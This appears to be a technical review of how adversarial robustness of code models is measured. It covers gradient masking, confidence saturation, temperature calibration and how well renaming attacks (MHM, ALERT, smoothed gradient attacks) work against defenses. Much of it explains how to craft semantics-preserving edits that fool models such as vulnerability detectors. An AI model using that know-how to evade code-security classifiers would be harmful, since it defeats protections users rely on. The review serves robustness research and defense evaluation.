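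*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) addresses part of this criticism. CLEVER uses the logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each class before converting them into probabilities. Because logits have no maximum, the conversion can't flatten them. A rounding step before the model still needs separate treatment.

Athalye and colleagues group the masked gradients they found into three types by cause, and a defense can produce any of them without its designers intending to. "Shattered" gradients are missing or wrong, typically because of a step like the rounding above. "Stochastic" gradients vary from one run to the next because the defense is random. Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defense runs its input through many rounds of computation.

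With image models, a tester can check for gradient masking fairly easily by comparing gradient attacks with gradient-free ones. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) notes that models with masked gradients are often still vulnerable to attacks that don't use gradients. If such an attack beats a gradient attack on the same model, masking is a likely reason, because the gradient attack uses more information.

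Zhang and colleagues chose random sampling for MHM partly because they considered gradients hard to use on something as discrete as source code, and ALERT doesn't compute gradients either. That doesn't necessarily make code models easy to test, because both attacks still follow changes in the model's confidence, which are a crude measure of slope. If the confidence doesn't move, or moves for unrelated reasons, they have as little to guide them as a gradient attack has on the rounded pixels.

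### What can hide a harmful rename

Gradient attacks on code can choose poor replacement names even when the gradient is correct, because the gradient only roughly predicts how a whole new name will change the model's loss. Suppose the embedding of a name is a single number e and the loss is e(4 − e). The current name is at 0, where the slope is 4, and the candidate names are at 2 and 4. The gradient predicts that the loss will rise by 8 for the candidate at 2 and by 16 for the candidate at 4, but the true rises are 4 and 0. The attacker would therefore pick the candidate at 4, which doesn't raise the loss at all. For candidates in the same direction, the predicted rise grows with distance, so the method favors distant names, for which the prediction is least reliable.

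This happens on undefended models too, which is why Yefet and colleagues check each rename and then compute a new gradient. A defense could make this worse without removing any harmful names. SPACE, for example, trains the model to withstand small shifts in the embedding of each name. That should flatten the loss around the name, so the gradient would describe a small neighborhood that may contain no other name. Whether SPACE has this effect is unknown, because Li and colleagues tested it with MHM and ALERT, which don't use gradients.

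The loss can also be jagged, so that similar programs get quite different predictions. Suppose a model is 90% confident in the right answer. Renaming `buf` raises its confidence to 93%, renaming `len` raises it to 92%, and doing both lowers it to 40%. A greedy search tries each rename alone and keeps neither, because each one raises the confidence. MHM has a better chance, since its acceptance rule keeps the rename of `buf` with probability 0.07 / 0.10, or 70%. But it also has to propose the right pair of new names, and with 1,000 candidates for each variable there are a million pairs. One remedy for gradient attacks is to smooth the loss by averaging it over small random shifts.

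Some defenses rewrite the program before passing it to the model, for example by reformatting it or giving the variables standard names. Gradients can't pass through this step, just as they can't pass through Goodfellow's rounding. A query attack can still run because it needs only inputs and outputs, but the output doesn't change when the rewriting undoes the attack's edit. This can be real robustness, as when the rewriting replaces every variable name with the same symbol. It is masking only if some harmful edits survive the rewriting but the attack keeps trying edits that don't.

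Random outputs increase the number of queries an attacker needs. Suppose a defense randomly alters each program before classifying it, so that the reported confidence varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a useful rename lowers the average confidence by 2 points. An attacker who compares one query before the rename with one query after it will judge the rename correctly only about 56% of the time. To be right about 98% of the time, the attacker has to average 200 queries for each version, so an attacker limited to 300 queries couldn't reach that accuracy for even one rename. The harmful renames still exist, and the reported robustness depends heavily on the query limit.

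If the model returns only a label, the attacker can't distinguish a rename that nearly changes the prediction from one that does nothing, so the search has no guidance until the label changes. The attacker can look for harmful renames on a similar model and try them on this one. The attacker can also start with a program in which enough variables are renamed that the model gets it wrong, then undo the renames one at a time as long as the prediction stays wrong. A company that hides its model's probabilities can reasonably include label-only access in its threat model. But its own testers have the probabilities and logits, and should use them to measure how robust the model itself is.

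When a model's confidence is saturated, meaning so close to 100% that changes in it disappear in rounding, the probabilities it reports give an attacker hardly more information than the label alone.

### Saturation, worked through

A classifier converts its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class c the probability

exp(l_c) / (the sum of exp(l_i) over all classes i)

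where l_c is the logit of class c. With two classes, only the gap g between the logits matters, and the probability of the leading class is 1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

Suppose a vulnerability detector gives the right answer with a logit gap of 20, and renaming one variable reduces the gap to 18. The rename is useful to an attacker, because ten renames that each do as much would bring the gap to zero, where the prediction is about to flip. But most models compute in 32-bit arithmetic, which can't represent any number between about 0.99999994 and 1. When the gap is above about 17, the probability is closer to 1 than to 0.99999994, so the computer stores it as exactly 1 both before and after the rename.

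| | Confidence before the rename (gap 20) | Confidence after the rename (gap 18) | MHM's ratio for the rename |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 0.999999998 | 0.999999985 | 7.4 |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 1 | 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Logits divided by 10 | 0.881 | 0.858 | 1.19 |

The last column gives the ratio in MHM's acceptance rule, (1 − C(x′)) / (1 − C(x)), where C is the confidence in the right label. In exact arithmetic the ratio would be 7.4 and MHM would be certain to keep the rename, but in 32-bit arithmetic the ratio is zero divided by zero.

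When the ratio is zero divided by zero, the model no longer guides MHM's search, and what MHM does next depends on the implementation. Many numerical libraries return "not a number", and any less-than comparison with that value is false. Zhang and colleagues have MHM accept a rename if a random number between 0 and 1 is less than the ratio, so here it would reject. MHM then stays at the original program and tries one random rename after another. It can make progress only if a single rename lowers the confidence measurably below 1, so it cannot accumulate small gains. If the programmer avoids the division by zero by adding a tiny constant to the top and bottom, the ratio is 1 instead, and MHM accepts every rename, including those that widen the gap.

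Greedy search does no better, since all the candidate names tie. A gradient attack also loses much of its signal, because the usual loss has slope C(x) − 1 with respect to the correct class's logit, and that slope is now zero.

The probability of the wrong class still shows the change, however, because computers store numbers near 0 much more finely than numbers near 1. In this example that probability rises from 0.000000002 to 0.000000015, a difference that 32-bit arithmetic can easily represent. An attacker who tracked either that probability or the logits would see that the rename was working. Testers often have access to both. In *CodeBERT-Attack*, a set of scripts that attack code classifiers with MHM and other methods, the main script gets the logits from the model, converts them into probabilities, and records only the probability of the true class.

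Dividing the logits by 10 also restores the signal, and it changes none of the model's answers, since the largest logit is still the largest. But the divisor affects how often MHM accepts a rename that widens the gap. With the logits divided by 10, it would accept the reverse rename, from a gap of 18 back to 20, with a probability of 84%, compared with 14% in exact arithmetic without the division. With a much larger divisor, all the ratios are close to 1 and MHM's search is random again. So the attacker needs some way to choose the divisor, which is usually called the temperature.

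### The same effect measured on text

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) measured how much robustness a model can seem to gain from extreme confidence alone. They worked with English text, mainly using the pre-trained model DeBERTa to classify Rotten Tomatoes film reviews as positive or negative. One of the four standard attacks they ran against it, PWWS, ranks the words of a review by how much each affects the model's confidence and replaces them with synonyms. This is quite similar to ALERT's greedy search over variable names.

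They made models overconfident in two ways. The direct way was to divide a normally trained model's logits by a temperature far below 1, which multiplies the gaps between them. The indirect way was through training. They had noticed that DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training from image research, produced models that were almost always nearly 100% confident. DDi-AT finds several harmful versions of each training example, combines their gradients into one update of the weights, and rescales that update to a fixed length. The rescaling, called gradient normalization, turned out to cause the overconfidence. Average confidence on unedited reviews was 99.97% with it and 96.98% without it.

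Gradient normalization also raised the average confidence of a model with no adversarial training, from 97.08% to 99.96%. A likely reason is that gradients normally shrink as a model gets its training examples right, which slows training. Normalization gives every update the same length, so the logits can keep growing.

The table gives accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes. PGD is a form of adversarial training that, like SPACE, alters embeddings instead of words. For the last column, the attacker first rescaled the logits to make the model's confidence more realistic.

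| Model | No attack | PWWS | PWWS after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 88.96% | 20.42% | 20.46% |
| The same model with inflated confidence | 88.96% | 59.29% | 20.45% |
| Normal training with gradient normalization | 88.56% | 53.03% | 21.36% |
| DDi-AT | 87.90% | 61.07% | 23.08% |
| PGD with gradient normalization | 88.59% | 64.45% | 25.20% |
| PGD without gradient normalization | 88.24% | 26.70% | 26.74% |

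DDi-AT seemed to make the model three times as robust as normal training did, but nearly all of that gain disappeared. The remaining advantage of 2.66 points is not much larger than the variation between training runs.

The second row is the most important one. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which one is largest, so the model with inflated confidence gives the same answer as the normally trained one on every possible review, edited or not. The same edits fool both models, and their true robust accuracy is identical. Yet PWWS measured 20.42% for the normally trained model and 59.29% for the one with inflated confidence. At least 38.87 points of the higher figure must therefore come from the attack's failure to find edits that exist. DDi-AT's 61.07% might be defended by arguing that rescaling gives the attacker extra power and that the figure was real for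 ordinary attackers, but that argument can't explain the 59.29%.

The size of the effect varied with the data and the attack. On news articles, inflating the confidence raised accuracy under PWWS from 42.25% to 88.21%, so the attack hardly worked. On Twitter messages, accuracy rose only from 11.80% to 28.85%. On Rotten Tomatoes, DDi-AT scored 66.73% under an attack that edits single characters, compared with 20.11% for normal training, but under the BAE attack the scores were closer, at 39.18% and 31.39%.

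Raina and colleagues also checked whether inflated confidence was misdirecting the attack. They compared how PWWS ranked the words of each review for the normal model and for the same model with inflated confidence. The rank correlation averaged only 0.28, where 1 would mean the same order. With two classes and exact arithmetic, the order couldn't have changed, because a larger logit gap always means a higher probability. So the change presumably comes from rounding, as in the vulnerability detector example.

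The attacker can choose the temperature in two ways. The simpler one is calibration, which means making the model's confidence match how often it is right. The attacker collects some labeled, unedited examples and finds the temperature T that minimizes

the sum over examples of −log P(right label; T)

where P is the softmax probability after dividing the logits by T. This loss is large when a model is very confident and wrong, so an overconfident model gets a T above 1. The attacker then searches for harmful edits on the rescaled model and tries the results on the original one. They work there too, since both models give the same answers. The last column of the table uses this method.

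The second method runs the whole attack at each of several temperatures and keeps the temperature that gives the lowest model accuracy. This is much slower, but Raina and colleagues needed it for extremely underconfident models. They created one by setting the temperature far above 1, which gave it an average confidence of 50.00007%. In 32-bit arithmetic, that is only about a dozen steps above one half, which leaves an attack little room to detect differences. The model's accuracy under PWWS was 25.17%. Calibration failed to find a good temperature and raised accuracy to 27.58%, while the slower method lowered it to 20.86%. Calibration takes so little compute that Raina and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for every robustness evaluation.

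Calibration revealed the problem much better than reusing adversarial reviews made for the normal model. Under PWWS, DDi-AT scored 50.00% on the reused reviews but 23.08% after calibration. This agrees with Wen and colleagues' results on replayed programs.

Masking can also mislead a developer choosing between versions of a defense. Raina and colleagues trained DDi-AT with five different settings for the attack used in training. The setting with the highest accuracy under PWWS before calibration, 61.07%, dropped 38 points after it, to the lowest of the five. The setting with the lowest accuracy before calibration, 31.68%, used the most thorough attack in training and fell only to 29.92%. A developer who picked the best score without calibrating would therefore have chosen the least robust setting, though the exact order is uncertain because some scores varied by 10 or 20 points between training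 runs. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that gradient masking is a matter of degree and proposes measuring it, much as validation accuracy is used to measure overfitting. The drop after calibration could serve as such a measure for saturation.

Some robustness gains were unchanged after calibration. PGD without gradient normalization gave a small gain, about 6 points under PWWS. Adding character-level adversarial examples to the training data raised accuracy under the same character-level attack from 20.11% to 37.43%.

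Raina and colleagues then used temperature to get a real gain in robustness. They trained the model with its logits divided by 200, so it could fit the data only by pushing the logits much further apart, which gave an attack more distance to cover. On Rotten Tomatoes, this raised accuracy under PWWS from 21.36% to 31.49%, measured after calibration, and lowered ordinary accuracy by about one point. On Twitter messages, accuracy under attack rose only from 11.80% to 12.68%. This training also makes a model overconfident once its temperature returns to 1, so without calibration the measured gain would combine real and false robustness.

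### Why defensive distillation barely slowed a text attack

Defensive distillation, an older defense from image research, also trains at a high temperature. The defender trains one network, divides its logits by a temperature such as 20, and records the resulting probabilities for each training example. A second network of the same size then learns to match those probabilities at the same temperature. The defender sets the temperature back to 1 when deploying the second network, which makes every logit gap 20 times as large as in training. *On Extensions of CLEVER* lists the method among those that make the gradient vanish numerically.

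*Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (Soll, Hinz and colleagues, 2019) tests defensive distillation on two text classifiers, one for news articles and one for Amazon film reviews. The attack goes through a text's words in order of gradient size. It deletes adverbs and either replaces other words or inserts new ones next to them, using a list of synonyms, common typing errors and words that occur in only one class.

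Distillation barely reduced the attack's success rate. On news articles, the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time without distillation and between 97.2% and 98.1% with it, depending on the temperature. On film reviews, distillation lowered the success rate from 98.4% to between 96.1% and 97.4%. It also lowered ordinary accuracy on the film reviews from 88.5% to at most 82.5%.

Soll and colleagues suggest that the attack succeeded because it uses the gradient only to decide which words matter most, whereas an image attack adds the gradient to the input and so needs its exact value. This reasoning is plausible, since a gradient that has shrunk by the same factor for every word still gives the right order. But it can't be the whole explanation, because PWWS also ranks words by their effect on the model, and saturation severely weakened it.

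Two things might explain the difference. Soll and colleagues don't report how confident their distilled models were, so the models may not have been saturated enough to make the ranking unreliable. Their attack also seems to have had no limit on edits. If an attack can keep changing words until the prediction flips, a poor ranking only means it needs more changes. There is some evidence of this, since the average number of changes to a film review rose from 14.8 without distillation to between 17.3 and 19.3 with it. With a limit of three or four changes, distillation might have looked considerably better while still hiding just as many harmful edits from the attack.

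### From text to code

No published work appears to have measured this kind of masking directly on a code model, for example by rescaling its logits and rerunning MHM. The claim that saturation hides harmful renames in code, as it hides harmful synonyms in English, is therefore an inference.

There are good reasons to expect that inflating a code model's confidence would also hinder attacks on it. The arithmetic is the same for any classifier with a softmax output, and MHM and ALERT, like PWWS, rely on the probability of the correct class. CodeBERT also has the same architecture as RoBERTa, which Raina and colleagues tested. Inflating RoBERTa's confidence raised its accuracy under PWWS from 21.23% to 58.66%, about as much as for DeBERTa.

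It is harder to say how often this happens in practice, since a defended code model has to be extremely confident before rounding matters. For one defense, there is some indirect evidence against it. Zhang and colleagues retrained the syntax-tree model ASTNN on programs produced by MHM, and MHM's success rate fell from 92.1% to 54.7%. If retraining had just inflated ASTNN's confidence, its mistakes would have had very large losses, since a mistake with a logit gap of 20 adds a loss of about 20. The retrained model got 1.9% of the test programs wrong and had an average loss of 0.057. Even if all of that loss came from the mistakes, the average loss per mistake would be only 0.057 / 0.019 = 3, equivalent to giving the right label a probability of about 5%. ASTNN was therefore far less confident in its mistakes than the inflated text models. It could still be saturated on the programs it gets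 right, which are the ones MHM attacks, so this evidence makes masking less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Saturation is also unlikely to explain much on defect detection, where the models' low accuracy suggests low confidence. Clone detection is more worth checking, because ALERT's low success rate against GraphCodeBERT on that task is still unexplained. Calibrating GraphCodeBERT and running ALERT again would be an easy way to test whether saturation is part of the reason.

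## How far does measured robustness fall under a better gradient-guided attack?

Two studies of function naming show how a better gradient attack changes a defense's reported robustness. In 2020, Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained models to withstand edits chosen using gradients. In 2021, a different group improved the attack, kept most of the same kinds of edit, and tested both versions on models trained against each one. The model both groups attacked is seq2seq, a small recurrent network that reads a function as a sequence of tokens and writes its name one word at a time. It is long out of date, but nobody seems to have published the same comparison on a newer code model.

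### Training against one edit

Ramakrishnan and colleagues allow eight kinds of edit. Three rename a local variable, a parameter or an object field, and a fourth replaces a true/false value with a comparison such as `x == x`. Another three insert a print statement, code that never runs, or a try/catch block. The last unrolls a loop once.

Most of these edits need a name or a string. The attack first writes a sketch, which is the edited program with holes for the names and strings, and then uses gradients to choose what fills them. An attacker with a budget of k edits repeats this for different sequences of k edits and keeps the program with the highest loss.

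Comparing eight kinds of single edit takes little compute, but there are 32,768 sequences of five edits, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained with only one edit per program (k = 1). To save more time, they used a single gradient step to choose names for the holes, and did this only once per pass through the training data. For most of each pass, the model therefore trained on names chosen to fool a slightly earlier version of itself.

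The defense worked well anyway. On Java functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of open-source code, seq2seq got these F1 scores:

| Training | No attack | One edit | Five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.3 | 17.2 | 9.8 |
| Adversarial, with one edit | 37.8 | 32.8 | 29.7 |

One edit lowered the ordinary model's score by almost half and the trained model's by about 13%. Five edits lowered them by 70% and 21%. The first edit caused most of the loss for both models. The other four lowered the trained model's score by only 3.1 more points, although it had never encountered them in combination.

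The five-edit attack tried only ten of the 32,768 sequences on each program. If 1% of the sequences would break a given program, ten random tries would include at least one of them about 10% of the time, and fifty tries about 39%. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues raised the number of tries to fifty, the trained model's F1 fell from 29.7 to 27.4. More tries wouldn't have raised the ordinary model's F1 of 9.8, so the defense still added at least 17.6 points. This is good evidence that the gain didn't depend on trying so few sequences. But the attack fills the holes in the same way on all fifty tries, so a flaw in that step would affect every one of them.

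The gains were much smaller for code2seq, the study's other naming model. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found it harder to make robust than seq2seq, and it had weaknesses that seq2seq lacked. A plausible reason is that code2seq also takes paths through the program's syntax tree as input. One inserted block can add or alter many paths at once, whereas seq2seq gets only a few extra tokens. The try/catch edit fits this explanation because it did a lot of damage to code2seq, while the later group found its effect on seq2seq negligible and dropped the edit.

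### Choosing where to edit

*Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations* (Srikant, Liu and colleagues, 2021) says that the older attack optimizes only the replacement name and picks the place to change at random. In one example, a Python method called `__call__` copies its arguments into an object. The older attack randomly picks the loop variable `key` and renames it `save`, but seq2seq still predicts "call". Renaming the parameter `a` to `datetime` changes the prediction to "create".

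Srikant and colleagues use the word "site" for each place in the code that an attacker can edit. If the attacker may rename variables and insert print statements, a function with the lines `b = 0` and `r = b + 5` has five sites, which are the two variable names and the positions before, between and after the lines. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, there are 5 × 10 = 50 ways to make one edit. There are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ways to make two, since there are ten pairs of sites and ten tokens for each site in a pair. In their illustration, renaming `b` to `world` and printing "set" at the end makes the model predict "delete".

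To search over places and tokens together, they write the edited program as

P′ = (1 − z) · P + z · u

P is the original program, with each token as a one-hot vector. The list z marks each position with 1 to edit it or 0 to leave it alone, and u holds a proposed new token for each position. The attacker looks for the z and u that maximize the model's loss on the edited program P′, changing at most k sites. A variable counts as one site however often it occurs.

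A switch that must be either 0 or 1 can't be adjusted in small gradient steps. Srikant and colleagues therefore let each switch in z take any value between 0 and 1, and let each proposed token in u be a mixture of tokens whose weights add up to 1. After every gradient step, they move z and u to the nearest values that respect these limits and the edit budget. At the end, they treat the fractions as probabilities and draw actual sites and tokens from them.

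Updating z and u at the same time works poorly, and the chain rule suggests why. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to what the model reads at position i, the slopes are:

slope for the switch z_i = g · (u_i − P_i)

slope for the token u_i = z_i · g

When the search optimizes switches and tokens together, it hardly improves the token at a site whose switch is almost off, and it doesn't turn on the switch at a site whose proposed token is harmless. It can therefore miss the best site in the program because it never tried the right name there. Srikant and colleagues found that this joint search tended to get stuck, so they alternated between optimizing the switches with the tokens fixed and optimizing the tokens with the switches fixed. Each round takes twice as much computation as a joint step, but three rounds were enough where the joint search needed about ten steps.

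Their other improvement addresses a jagged loss, which can mislead a gradient search even on an undefended model. They replace the loss with an average over small random shifts:

L_smooth(z, u) = average of L(z + μξ, u + μτ)

Here ξ and τ are random vectors of length at most 1, and μ is 0.01. A narrow bump beside the current token can point the gradient in the wrong direction, but averaging over shifts wider than the bump recovers the broader slope. In practice, the attack averages the gradient over ten random shifts and shifts only u, which was found to matter most.

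### What the better search found

Srikant and colleagues attacked about 2,800 Python and 2,300 Java functions that an undefended seq2seq model had named entirely correctly. Their attack success rate counts words in the predicted names, not programs. For example, if ten functions have two-word names and the attack makes one word wrong in each of four names, the rate is 20%, although 40% of the functions now have a wrong name. These figures therefore can't be compared directly with the rates for MHM or ALERT.

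| Attack on the undefended model | Python, k = 1 | Python, k = 5 | Java, k = 1 | Java, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sites, tokens by gradient | 19.87% | 37.50% | 22.93% | 33.16% |
| Joint search | 23.32% | 41.95% | 23.26% | 33.65% |
| Alternating search | 23.16% | 43.53% | 25.95% | 33.41% |
| Joint search with smoothing | 23.95% | 48.70% | 26.71% | 38.30% |
| Alternating search with smoothing | 30.25% | 51.68% | 29.08% | 40.53% |

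Alternating search with smoothing (hereafter "the smoothed attack") did best in every column. On Python with one edit, it spoiled about 50% more words than the random-site attack. Every row in a column uses the same kinds of edit and the same edit budget, so the gain comes from better search within one threat model. Raising the edit budget k from 1 to 5 lifted the random-site attack from 19.87% to 37.50%, and the smoothed attack achieved well over half of that increase with a single edit.

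Smoothing contributed more than the choice of sites. With one edit on Python, alternating search alone added 3.3 points to the random-site attack, and smoothing added another 7.1. On Java with five edits, choosing the sites added 0.25 points and smoothing added 7.1. The small gain from choosing sites is somewhat surprising, since there are 15,504 ways to pick five sites out of twenty and a random pick should rarely be the best one. Perhaps many combinations work about equally well, or the search over sites isn't very good.

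More edits bring diminishing returns. The smoothed attack spoiled about 30% of the words with one edit, 52% with five, and about 60% with twenty. The random-site attack gained little after about ten edits.

Part of the smoothed attack's advantage may come from extra computation. Averaging over ten shifts makes each gradient for the tokens take about ten times as much computation, so three rounds take roughly thirty times as much as one gradient step. Srikant and colleagues report that additional iterations don't help the random-site attack, but those iterations reuse the same badly chosen sites. Restarting at different sites would be a better use of the computation. With one edit and thirty tries, an attacker could test every site in a short function. Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared several sequences of edits per program, so if the rerun drew its sites only once, as the description by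 Srikant and colleagues suggests, it was weaker than the original attack. It is unknown how much of the gap repeated draws would close.

Srikant and colleagues report that choosing both sites and tokens at random succeeded on 0.00% of words, even with five edits. That is hard to believe for thousands of functions, given that a single random edit lowered code2seq's F1 by 0.3 to 1.4 points. The experiment also treats inserting a print statement as a semantics-preserving edit, which strictly speaking it isn't, because it changes the program's output. The main result still holds without print statements. In that test, on Python with one edit, the random-site attack succeeded on 16.39% of words and the smoothed attack on 26.46%.

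### How a weak attack can understate a defense

Srikant and colleagues also trained seq2seq against each attack, using one edit per program on the Python data, and tested every model with three attacks. The success rates were:

| Training | Random-site attack | Alternating attack | Smoothed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.87% | 23.16% | 30.25% |
| Against the random-site attack | 17.99% | 18.87% | 19.11% |
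| Against the smoothed attack | 12.73% | 13.01% | 13.75% |

The older defense lowered the success rate of the attack it was trained on by only 1.88 points, so testing with that attack alone would have made it look nearly useless. Under the smoothed attack, it lowered the rate by 11.14 points. The defended model's rate was slightly higher under the smoothed attack, rising from 17.99% to 19.11%, but the undefended model's rate rose far more, so the measured benefit of the defense grew almost sixfold.

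The benefit is a difference between two attack success rates, and a weak attack can get either of them wrong. If both models face the weak attack and then the strong one, the benefit changes by

(extra successes on the undefended model) − (extra successes on the defended model)

In this case that is 10.38 − 1.12 = 9.26 points. A weak attack makes a defense look less effective than it is when it misses more adversarial examples on the undefended model than on the defended one, and more effective when the reverse happens. Defenses that mask gradients or saturate a model's confidence look more effective than they are, as happened with the overconfident text models of Raina and colleagues.

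Smoothing added 7.1 points on the undefended model, but only 0.2 on the model trained against the random-site attack and 0.7 on the one trained against the smoothed attack. The random-site attack may miss so little on the trained models because adversarial training flattened the loss around each program, so that an ordinary gradient was already enough to find most of the changes that fool the model. All three attacks could also be failing on the trained models for some shared reason. They all rely on gradients of the same loss, so their agreement is little evidence of what a query attack such as MHM would find, and Srikant and colleagues didn't run one.

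Training against the smoothed attack worked better than the older defense under all three attacks, including the random-site attack that the older defense was built for. So training with a better search also made models more robust to weaker searches, at least within this family of attacks.

These tests all use one edit. On the undefended model, the gap between the random-site and smoothed attacks widened from 10 points with one edit to 14 with five. It is unknown whether the gap also widens on the adversarially trained models. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attacked a defended model with five edits, but used the older method of choosing sites and names. No published test appears to combine five edits, the smoothed attack and an adversarially trained model, so the 11-point benefit has been shown only for attackers who make a single edit.

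The size of the effect is also uncertain, because a later experiment found a very different result for the older defense. In *CLAWSAT*, Jia, Srikant and colleagues (2022) retrained it on functions from the same Python collection and tested it with one edit at a random site. The attack lowered the ordinary model's F1 from 33.33 to 26.16, a loss of about 22%, which is close to the 2021 figures. But it lowered the defended model's F1 only from 33.03 to 32.20, a loss of 2.5%, so by this measurement the old attack was enough to detect the defense's benefit.

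Unlike the 2021 experiment, Jia and colleagues' also scores functions that the model names wrongly without an attack. This difference probably doesn't explain the discrepancy, because the two ways of scoring agree for the undefended model. The 2021 group may have trained the older defense less successfully. Jia and colleagues averaged five runs, with standard deviations of about 0.3 points, while the 2021 table doesn't report variation between runs. The 2021 table still shows that a weak attack can hide most of a defense's benefit, but the rise from 2 to 11 points might not be typical.

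### Later attacks on trained models

CLAWSAT is a defense that first trains a model to give similar internal representations to a program and edited versions of it. Some of these versions are chosen by gradient to make the representations differ as much as possible. CLAWSAT then fine-tunes the model for naming, alternating passes of ordinary and adversarial training. On Python functions, the model scored 42.12 without an attack and 40.70 under a one-edit attack. ContraCode, an earlier method that uses only random edits, scored 36.28 and 28.97.

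Much of CLAWSAT's improvement over older defenses comes from higher accuracy on unattacked code. CLAWSAT lost 3.4% of its score to the attack, compared with 2.5% for plain adversarial training, the method from 2020, so the result isn't evidence that CLAWSAT resists edits better. Someone choosing a model would still prefer CLAWSAT because it names more functions correctly both with and without the attack.

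Jia and colleagues also varied the edit budget:

| Edits allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 of ContraCode | 28.97 | 28.29 | 27.32 | 26.24 | 25.14 |
| F1 of CLAWSAT | 40.70 | 40.58 | 39.67 | 38.90 | 38.10 |

CLAWSAT's score falls slowly, much as the trained model's did in 2020. But the attack again picked its sites at random, even though Srikant was an author of both papers and the stronger attack was already available. The score of 38.10 is therefore an upper bound that a known attack might well lower. Jia and colleagues suggest that stronger attacks may be needed to understand why their models benefit from milder adversarial training. Mild training may look sufficient partly because the test is also mild.

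In *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) took adversarial programs that the smoothed 2021 attack had produced against an undefended seq2seq model and gave them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other large models. This tests how well the programs transfer, but it doesn't retest the trained defenses.

A recent case in which a better attack removed most of a defense's benefit comes from code search. *Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) renames the identifiers in an irrelevant piece of code so that a search engine returns it for a chosen query. The attack uses gradients to estimate how much each new token would raise the similarity between the code and the query, and adds a bonus for tokens close to the query's words. It has no edit budget and may rename every identifier.

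They fine-tuned CodeT5+, a model that turns code and queries into vectors for comparison, to resist this attack. They trained one version only for robustness and another for both robustness and ordinary search. The table shows how much the attack raised similarity (multiplied by 100) when they reused code made to attack the original model and when they reran the attack on the fine-tuned one.

| CodeT5+ | Right code in the top five, no attack | Gain, replayed | Gain, rerun |
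|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.0% | 39.90 | 39.90 |
| Mixed fine-tuning | 89.4% | 4.00 | 34.70 |
| Fine-tuning for robustness only | 42.6% | −22.70 | 7.14 |

Under replay, mixed fine-tuning seems to solve the problem without a downside, cutting the attacker's gain by 35.90 points. Rerunning the attack on the fine-tuned model shrinks that reduction to 5.20 points. This is the reverse of what happened with seq2seq. Replay underestimates the attacker's gain by 30.70 points on the fine-tuned model but not on the original, because the replayed code was made for the original. Wang and colleagues call the rerun attack adaptive, but they only recomputed it for the new weights, and an attack redesigned for the defense might increase the attacker's gain further.

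The model fine-tuned for robustness alone withstood the rerun attack fairly well, but it then found the right code only about half as often. Some of its apparent robustness may be an artifact of the measure. A model that has lost much of its ability to tell pieces of code apart may give them all similar scores, and then no renaming can raise the similarity by much. Measuring how often the attacked code reaches the fine-tuned models' top five results would settle this.

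The same study shows that testers can overestimate a model's robustness if they rely only on attacking it directly by gradient. When Wang and colleagues ran their attack on OASIS, a code search model trained partly with robustness in mind, it raised the similarity by 13.68 points on Python code and 9.21 on C++. Code they had made to attack CodeT5+ raised it by 18.15 and 13.10 points when reused on OASIS. An attack with access to OASIS's own gradients should do at least as well as one made for a different model, so the direct search must have missed effective names.

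## What do more queries and more kinds of edits reveal?

A black-box attack's success depends on which names it can choose from, the order it tries them in, and how many queries it makes. Some attacks also change the program's structure. When one attack beats another, it matters which of these differences is responsible, because only searching better over the same set of allowed edits tests a defense's original claim.

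### Which names the attack can choose

Du, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, compared five black-box attacks on CodeBERT and two other pre-trained models. They attacked up to 4,000 programs for each of three tasks, which were clone detection, vulnerability detection and code summarization (describing a function in English). None of the models had a defense. The averages over all models and tasks were:

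| Attack | Edits | Success rate | Queries per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | Random names, many rounds | 57.83% | 1,614 |
| WIR-Random | Random names, most important variable first | 38.77% | 213 |
| ACCENT | Names similar to the old one | 36.40% | 160 |
| ALERT | Names that a pre-trained model suggests | 20.32% | 1,946 |
| StyleTransfer | Random structural edits, no renaming | 12.12% | 446 |

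WIR-Random and ALERT both had 30 candidate names per variable and started with the variables that matter most. ALERT also runs a genetic search, but it succeeded about half as often as WIR-Random and used nine times as many queries. This is probably because ALERT only considers names that fit the surrounding code, which affect the model less than random names do.

More search also raises an attack's success rate. MHM picks names at random, as WIR-Random does, but it can try 30 names in each of 100 rounds. Its success rate was 19 percentage points higher than WIR-Random's, and it used between seven and eight times as many queries. Both attacks only rename, so the gain comes from searching the same kind of edit more thoroughly.

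MHM's results on clone detection help separate the effect of the names from that of the search. When Yang and colleagues gave MHM the same candidate names as ALERT, it fooled CodeBERT on 20.05% of programs, compared with 27.79% for ALERT. In the later study, which used programs from the same collection, MHM with random names fooled CodeBERT on 47.13%. The later CodeBERT model wasn't simply easier to fool, because ALERT's success rate against it was only 14.48%. ALERT has the better search, but its choice of names lowers its success rate more than the search raises it.

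RNNS, an attack by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, uses a much larger pool of names, taken from real code. Its results partly explain why GraphCodeBERT withstood ALERT so well on clone detection. In their tests, MHM and ALERT each fooled the model on only about a tenth of programs, while RNNS fooled it on 41.28% and used fewer queries per program than ALERT (1,122 compared with 1,467). Names that could fool the model therefore existed for at least four programs in ten, but MHM and ALERT failed to find them for most of those programs.

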